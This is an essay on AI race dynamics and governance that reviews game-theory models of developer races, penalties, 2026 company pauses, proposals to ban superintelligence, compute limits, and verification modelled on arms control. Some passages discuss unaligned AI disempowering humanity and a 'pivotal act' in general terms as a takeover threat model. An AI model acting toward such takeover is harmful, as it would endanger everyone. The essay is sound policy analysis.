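Rules can also slow down something worth having quickly. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to find out when this happens. In their model, two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize and earn a smaller income in each round. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and move *s* times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so over time one kind of behaviour spreads.

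When the prize is close and large, the outcome depends almost entirely on *s* and *p*:

- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers race, and on average they are better off for it.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers race although they would all be better off if everyone were safe.
- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the danger is so great that developers choose safety without being told to.

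For developers who gain 50% more speed by cutting corners, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. A safety rule helps between them, but does more harm than good below 33% and is unnecessary above 78%. The range where it helps grows as more developers join the race, because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win.

If the prize is a long way off, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues would then want regulators to encourage risk-taking.

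The model is a useful reminder that a rule can do harm, but its 33% boundary doesn't apply to superintelligence. In the main version, only the unsafe developer suffers the disaster. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which the racers share the disaster, with similar results when the prize is near, but "better off" still refers only to the racers. People outside the race would lose everything in an extinction and get little of the prize, so hardly any of them would accept a 30% risk, even if it might be worth taking for a company's investors.

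### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

More recent models estimate how much one company can achieve by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies developing AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

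Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. If the three companies decided together, they would accept a delay that cut cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A company deciding alone would require a cut of about 0.083, 33 times as much. This is partly because it counts only its own third of the losses its speed may cause, but more because it would fall behind in competing for customers and profits.

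| What the three companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace they would choose together, and the others respond | 57% |
| All must spend 25% of their computing power on safety, but may race | 54% |
| A common rule slows all of them, by a year at most | 47% |
| A common rule slows all of them, with no time limit | 6% |

A company that slows down alone achieves 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to every company. Its rivals slow down a little, but most of the danger remains. Making companies spend more on safety also helps less than one might hope, because they respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan thinks the White House Accord will not slow the race. The Accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies can go.

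Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and these percentages are not forecasts. When he starts from 25% instead, the unlimited rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The rule nearly halts work on making models more capable, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06% and stretching an 18-month period to 69 months. It reduces risk only because safety research progresses in the meantime. Gan finds that if researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would make matters worse, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. Likewise, coordination in the two-company example gains nothing if care doesn't help.

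### When companies might slow down without a law

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. There is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

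The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If the effective hazard (roughly, how quickly racing would cause a disaster) is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above 1, constant racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

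In that middle range, a threat can hold the firms to a safe pace, because each knows that if it is caught cheating, the other will race. The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. A firm that keeps its best models secret for a year can build up a year's lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend revealing internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

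This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards. Knowing that a rival is close behind makes companies more reckless if they are going to race whatever happens, but companies trying to keep an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it. So disclosure is much more useful alongside a limit on speed than without one.

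*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how poor monitoring can keep a dangerous race going. When the danger is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" where competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. In that model, inspections slow the race during development but make the last stage, when a developer is close enough to break away and finish, less stable.

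The analysis above may exaggerate how much companies gain by racing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most race models assume the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems might exist side by side. If the losing company in the original two-company example got 50 instead of 0, the gain from being fast would fall from 16.5 to 2.25 against a careful rival, and from 21 to 9 against a fast one.

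Customers can also push developers towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI system and have to pay when it goes wrong. In this model, they will pay more for a safer system, and competition between them generally increases investment in safety. This probably describes everyday failures well, since a bank will avoid a system that leaks its clients' data. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for a 1% lower chance of human extinction, because it would get almost none of the benefit.

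### How large a penalty would have to be

A company considering breaking a rule will care about the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the fine. A developer with annual turnover of €50 billion might think winning the race would be worth €500 billion. Under the EU AI Act, the largest fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which for this developer is €1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €750 million.

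In the two-company example, care became the better choice once the expected penalty passed 21% of the value of winning. Here, the fine would have to exceed €105 billion, 70 times the maximum, even if the regulator caught every offender. The maximum fine may well persuade a company to file its reports on time, but it would not persuade one to give up a lead in a race for superintelligence.

Losing the European market would cost the developer much more than the fine. If a quarter of its turnover came from Europe, it would lose €62.5 billion in sales over five years' exclusion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss would be about €31 billion, which is more than 40 times the expected fine but well short of €105 billion. The expected loss would be enough to deter a company that valued winning at €100 billion.

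A regulator could also take away the prize, for example by banning the use or sale of any model that its developer had built recklessly. In the two-company example, a company facing a fast rival gets 40 by racing and 19 by being careful. If a company caught racing lost everything, being careful would be the better choice as long as the chance of detection was above 52.5%, even if the rival was never caught.

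Han and colleagues found something similar when they modelled a small penalty. In their model, a regulator who catches an unsafe developer takes away only its income for that round. When the prize is near, that income is trivial by comparison, so the chance of detection drops out of their conditions. Better inspectors would not help if the penalty stayed that small.

But a government can only take away a prize while it is still more powerful than the winner. A developer that expects a superintelligence to make it richer than any country may not worry about losing European sales, so the authorities would need to be able to stop the training.

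### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped this promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One would expect this change from a company that wants to be careful only if its rivals are, but also from one that simply wanted to keep going, so we can't tell from the change alone which kind Anthropic is.

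Fudenberg and Koh report that *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter AI company employees published in July, had more than 1,300 signatures by September. They also report that Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. It could take that step alone without falling behind, but the other two require others to act.

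Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A chief executive who endorses a slowdown that depends on everybody else gives up nothing until everybody else agrees. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, although he also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Several companies have in fact stopped work on their own. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argued that AI development has all the features of a coordination failure that is very hard to escape, and observed that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". Within nine months some had:

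- In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after more trouble with its agents, the Associated Press reported.

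These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the race argument, that competition always keeps a company from stopping alone. They are weaker evidence against more moderate forms because they were short. OpenAI released its next models in November. In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company that fell two weeks behind two equal rivals would see its chance of winning drop from 33.3% to about 32.5%, a small sacrifice for fixing a serious fault. If it fell a year behind, its chance would drop to about 17%. No leading company has yet stopped for a year while its rivals carried on, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that one would.

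The companies also paused after embarrassing failures of their own systems. A developer of superintelligence might have to stop because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet, which is harder.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

If all the leading companies want to slow down together, they could in principle sign a contract. One obstacle is competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. An agreement not to train a better model for a year would keep an improved product from customers, so a prosecutor might treat it as a cartel.

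Antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation between developers. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to certain joint research ventures and work on common standards, which means officials weigh the benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning the agreement automatically. He thinks his model supports treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Executives who meet every month to discuss safety could easily end up discussing prices. He notes that even the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, though the Accord does not limit speed.

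Allowing companies to make an agreement would not ensure that they kept it, either. A company could still get ahead by secretly training a better model while the others complied. To catch it, the others would have to inspect its data centres, and it might not let competitors in. The agreement also would not bind companies that never signed it, including any founded later.

A statute avoids most of these difficulties. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, officials can inspect things that rival companies can't, and the law also covers companies that would have refused to sign an agreement. But a statute normally applies only within the country that passed it, and countries may race each other much as companies do.

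### After the first aligned system

In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, argues that one aligned superintelligence would not make people safe, because somebody else could still build an unaligned one. He thinks the danger therefore continues after somebody wins the race, which is where race models usually end. If twenty developers each built a superintelligence with an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance that all twenty would turn out well would be only about 36% (0.95²⁰).

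Barten sees three ways to deal with the danger from unaligned AI. An aligned system could perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. The usual example, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is melting every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. Aligned systems might instead be able to protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely. Governments could also control who has access to the hardware or data needed to build advanced AI.

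Barten thinks the leading companies have no plans for a pivotal act, and he expects attack to be easier than defence, so he sees regulation as the remaining option. If governments can keep advanced AI from almost everyone, they can keep it from the leading companies too, and people can survive without anyone solving alignment. Aligning a superintelligence would still be useful for curing diseases or making people richer, but Barten would leave it to industry to do that work and prove that the result is safe.

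One commenter replied that a properly aligned AI could defend people very well. It could use its head start to build up industry, find weaknesses in computer systems before attackers did, and block biological weapons. A later, unaligned system would then face an opponent with vastly more resources. In that case, a permanent ban would be necessary only if alignment had failed.

Barten answered that an aligned AI has to do what people want, and that people would be frightened of a machine building a huge industrial base, even if its makers said it was well-behaved. He also doubted that the first AI able to take over the world would already be able to build such a base. The commenter thought rivalry between countries would overcome people's reluctance. That may be right, but people would then have accepted the expansion because they were afraid of falling behind, and that fear is what makes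 a race dangerous.

Another commenter called the choice between regulation and a pivotal act a false one. Regulation could hold for some years while aligned AI helped develop better defences and ways to enforce the rules, until the danger had passed. This seems more realistic than either extreme, though the commenter conceded that it assumes AI improves fairly slowly.

The most worrying objection is that a government that could reliably stop anyone from ever building a dangerous AI would need great powers of surveillance, which it might use against its critics or to stay in office forever. Barten replied that some companies and researchers would lose certain freedoms, which is common enough, but that people would keep their democracies. He added that companies already want rules to keep advanced AI away from almost everyone else, and that enforcing those rules would take nearly the same powers.

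The two sides may have been picturing different amounts of enforcement. As long as only a few companies with enormous data centres can train a frontier model, inspectors can watch those data centres and leave everyone else alone. If people could one day train a superintelligence on ordinary computers linked together, inspectors would have to look inside private homes. One commenter admitted that the rules he could think of to prevent such training seemed "quite authoritarian".

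## Prohibitions, computing limits and international verification

A ban on superintelligence could work even if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, because it only requires developers not to build one. It would need a definition that inspectors can apply, a way to catch violations, and the cooperation of rival countries.

### Three proposals for a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in Persuasion that the statement's supporters include Susan Rice, a former national security adviser,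 and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, who agree on little else.

The Statement is very short, which probably helped it attract such different people, but somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. If four in five alignment researchers trusted a new method and the rest thought it would kill everyone, a government could reasonably decide that there was a consensus or that there wasn't.

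On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would make the ban permanent. Even if researchers solved alignment, building a superintelligence would stay illegal until Congress changed the law. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules and began reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists penalties for breaking the ban of up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone built, which assumes that people could still destroy it.

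The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence. According to the summary, an AI system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office's press release, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", a much higher standard. A chatbot that translates, writes software and answers medical questions about as well as a typical graduate arguably already meets the summary's definition. Read literally, the summary might require destroying models that millions of people use at work.

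A stricter definition would have the opposite fault. If the law covered only systems that beat the best humans at everything, it would miss one that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but bad at poetry. To address this, the bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". That describes the danger well, but nobody can test for it before training, and testing for it afterwards could kill the testers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was still unreleased on the day of the announcement, so the drafters could have fixed some of these problems. They could not have fixed them all, because "superintelligence" is, as Gizmodo rightly says, a nebulous term.

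MIRI's draft treaty avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the computation used to train a model, which inspectors can measure without knowing how capable the model will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that sets two thresholds.

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft | For comparison |
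|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run | |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ and California's law at 10²⁶ |

The prohibition would therefore begin at a hundredth of the scale at which California starts to require documentation. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be fatal. Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, but people could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

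To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners.

The draft would also prohibit some research, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of chips. Scher and colleagues call prohibiting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which would make it easier for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

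If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The restrictions would end when, for example, alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is closer to being dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will be and a late ban would need to be more intrusive. Before anyone trains a dangerous model, inspectors only need to watch training, but once one exists, they would have to control every copy and everyone who runs one.

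### Why chips are the usual target

A developer needs ideas, data and thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Governments can do little about published ideas and data, because anyone can copy them and send them abroad in seconds. Chips, however, are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that most of the best designs come from Nvidia. A government that wanted to know where new chips were going would need to ask only a handful of companies.

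Inspectors can also work out how much training a site could have done by counting its chips, without seeing any of the owner's software. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so a data centre with 1,000 of them would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Large data centres are hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as a small city. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But such pictures do not show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer questions with an old one.

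One recent proposal would build this distinction into the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested a pause of about ten years in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Two of the researchers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would run existing models efficiently but would be of little practical use for training. Companies could keep selling their existing AI, which would reduce the economic harm of the pause.

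This would still leave companies with the training chips they already own. MIRI's argument for tracking down existing chips applies here, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored training chips, not their share of the world's total. If a secret project can find the 20,000 chips it needs second-hand, producing ten million harmless ones afterwards does not reduce the danger.

### How a limit on computing ages

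A compute limit becomes weaker over time, even if everybody obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will have fallen tenfold when *r*ᵗ = 10, which takes *t* = ln 10 / ln *r* years. A model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would then need only 10²⁴, which is MIRI's limit.

The table also shows when one good gaming computer, running for a year at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could train a model that today takes 10²⁷ operations to train. The 10²⁷ figure is only an example, because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence.

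| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until one desktop is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | About 12 years |
| 6 times | 15 months | About 7 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | About 4½ years |
| 60 times | 7 months | About 3 years |

This is how Yampolskiy's warning about desktop computers could come true. The last column does not account for improvements in the computers themselves, which would make the date earlier, or for practical obstacles such as a desktop's small memory, which would make it later.

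Scher and colleagues use the first rate, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. That range corresponds to computation falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so a rate of 6 is slightly above the top of it. Aaron Scher, who helped to write MIRI's draft, has since argued that the rate for catching up with existing models might be as high as 60. The rate of 16 is a case in between.

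Estimates can differ this much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. A researcher who uses exam-style tests may find faster progress, some of it because developers have learned to train for the tests.

A company that copies last year's best model can learn from that model's answers and avoid its maker's mistakes, so it spends much less than the first company did. The cost of reaching a completely new level of capability does not necessarily fall as quickly. For a ban, the rate at which that cost falls matters more while nobody has built a dangerous model. If somebody does build one, the faster fall in the cost of copying becomes relevant.

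Progress can also come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7 on its own. Another jump like that would use up about two years of a treaty's safety margin with little warning.

The margin in MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips could shrink quickly. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could easily break the main limit with a set that small. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, then after two years the same chips could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today in about 80 days. If it fell sixtyfold a year, they could do so in 12 days after one year.

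Governments could respond by lowering the limit. At the slowest rate in the table, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 10²³ after about two years and to 10²² after about four. Each cut would restrict more universities and small companies that had done nothing dangerous. Eventually governments would be inspecting people's homes, which Scher and colleagues say might not work and would certainly not be morally desirable.

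The alternative is to slow the progress itself, as MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to do. A ban on large training runs might slow it too, because researchers could no longer check whether a promising idea works at full scale. But nobody knows by how much, and a researcher with a good idea and a few chips is difficult to detect. A compute limit can therefore delay superintelligence for a long time if research slows too, but perhaps for only a few years if it doesn't.

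### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

A country that gives up an advantage will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how this could work for projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months. Each country would first declare what its large data centres had done. Inspectors would then need to confirm that:

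- the country's models and their outputs came from the declared work;
- the models have the properties the rules require;
- the known data centres did nothing else;
- there are no hidden data centres.

A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would spot a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a cheat would hide a data centre, and the chance of detection would be 30%.

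Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification. Each could in principle provide evidence on all four points, so a weakness in one need not make the whole system fail.

| Layer | How it would work | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own work for inspectors to analyse | Some versions are already common, but not ones that could resist a government determined to cheat. Countries might have to replace insecure chips |
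| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | No. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat part of it to check the declaration | No. Someone would have to develop and install the sensors and build the trusted computers |
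| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately, with protection and rewards | Yes, though success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes, though some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the others | Yes, but a country may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else |

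The three layers that exist now all depend on people. They should work best against a large project in a fairly open country, where hundreds of engineers would have to keep the secret. In a country that imprisons whistleblowers and their families, inspectors would have to rely much more on spies.

The technical layers could eventually provide better evidence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but much of the technology has yet to be built, and nobody has tested it against a capable opponent. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, likewise told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology for confidently verifying a Chinese slowdown does not exist yet. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part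 II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This doesn't necessarily contradict Harris, since a method can be feasible before anyone has built it.

MIRI's treaty would need more precise verification than Baker and colleagues set out to provide. A thousand H100s could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days and would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude such small projects, partly because their methods rely on sampling and estimates, so a minor violation can look like a measurement error. As long as dangerous training requires a large amount of computing, one could reasonably reply that a single run slightly above 10²⁴ would not produce a superintelligence, and that inspectors have a good chance of catching a project that keeps growing.

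Inspections also pose a risk to the country being inspected, because an inspector who can see everything a chip does could steal the model. Rivals will therefore refuse inspections unless the equipment can confirm that a data centre followed the rules without revealing its secrets. Both sides would need to approve any shared devices, since each will suspect the other of building in a way to spy.

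Even perfect verification would only reveal violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose methods Baker and colleagues took as a starting point, checks what countries do with nuclear material but cannot punish violations. It reports suspicious cases to other bodies, chiefly the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a response.

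### What happened with nuclear and biological weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it, film it and take samples.

The system has had serious failures. Iraq belonged to the treaty and let inspectors into its declared sites while secretly working on a bomb, which the inspectors learned only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought the right to visit undeclared sites as well. North Korea also joined the treaty, but it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Some of the credit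 belongs to alliances and the fear of retaliation rather than to inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

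Biological weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs with the same equipment used to make vaccines. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, specialised plants to produce.

Frontier AI currently looks more like the nuclear case because it needs rare chips and enormous buildings. But the computation needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling, while a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. If this continues for long enough, AI will become more like the biological case, and countries might be able to secretly break a treaty that inspectors could once enforce.

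The nuclear treaty also let five powers keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the leading countries themselves. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles. Each let the other's inspectors into its bases, and together they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Hostile governments can therefore accept intrusive inspections, at least when both think they would be safer without the weapons.

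### Where governments stand

No government has adopted a ban on superintelligence. In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Nautilus wrote in the autumn that the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation. After a summit in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Reuters, but this does not restrict AI development.

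[Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* collected many proposals that other countries made at the UN General Assembly in September. More than 30 countries supported a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should stay under "human direction, oversight and control". It called on countries to build on existing UN bodies and consider whether the world needs a new one. Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, Türkiye wanted a UN convention, and Britain suggested global principles. None of these would prohibit superintelligence, though countries could later negotiate a prohibition through a new institution.

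Progress at the UN tends to be slow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2013, and an attempt to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg discusses with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Dwan says governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, and developing countries often see different risks than the few countries that build the most advanced systems do.

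In the United States, President Trump could veto the Sanders and Casar bill, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after their victory in November, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if all of them supported the bill, which is unlikely, it would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more from bipartisan measures such as stricter chip export controls, which could also give the United States something to bargain with if it ever wants a treaty with China.

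A formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate too, and Harris calls it "a non-starter" for that reason. Presidents often make agreements with other countries without the Senate, but the next president can drop such an agreement more easily than a treaty.

Many people expect governments to act only after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Harris and his brother Edouard call such a crisis an "AI Chernobyl" and imagine, for example, a month-long power cut that kills two million people, after which Trump and Xi Jinping would deal with each other directly. History gives this view some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But governments that wait for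 a disaster would need inspection equipment immediately, and engineers may need years to develop it.

### Whether America has to wait for China

The most common argument against an American ban is that China would carry on and win. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

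But Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from the answers of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore have less to learn from. For example, if an American company kept a new model private for six extra months, its Chinese rivals would have six months less to learn from it.

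China also has far fewer chips. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to Rodriguez's *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Chinese companies depend heavily on American technology. The United States could therefore probably slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead. If it stopped alone for decades, China would eventually overtake it, even without American progress to follow.

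A larger lead might not persuade Americans to slow down, either. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of China is more psychological than technical, and that evidence of an American lead does little to calm it. If she is right, politicians could use "get ahead first" to argue against every slowdown, however large the lead became.

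The United States and China both have selfish reasons to consider a deal. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. As with companies, whether restraint is rational depends on whether each can tell that the other has stopped. A government that thinks it could control a superintelligence will also see the choice differently.

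A country might also restrain itself because its rivals are frightened. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that other countries might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that American AI threatened their survival. The United States might therefore become safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

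Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact between the two countries needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, not trust. But Scher and colleagues think the next country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years, so the United States and China would also need to persuade or pressure all other countries to join.

### Secret projects

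A ban on superintelligence would restrain companies that obey the law and might leave its development to those that don't. If the United States, China and thirty other countries stopped developing it, a government with a secret data centre would no longer have serious competition.

A secret project also could not easily buy new chips, recruit openly or learn from the latest public models, so it would probably progress much more slowly than today's companies do. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide from satellites, although 1,000 H100s would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The objection is therefore weak against a ban that starts soon, while dangerous projects still have to be large, but it gets stronger every year that research continues.

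Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty might fail. A government that suspected another country of secretly building a superintelligence might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build one first. It might instead attack the suspected site, which could start a nuclear war if the site belonged to a nuclear power. Good inspections reduce this danger because they can show that a suspected country is complying.

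### The power a ban would give to governments

MIRI's treaty also raises the fear that enforcement would give governments too much power, because officials would monitor data centres, question scientists and decide which research is legal. A government could, for example, classify a critic's work as restricted research.

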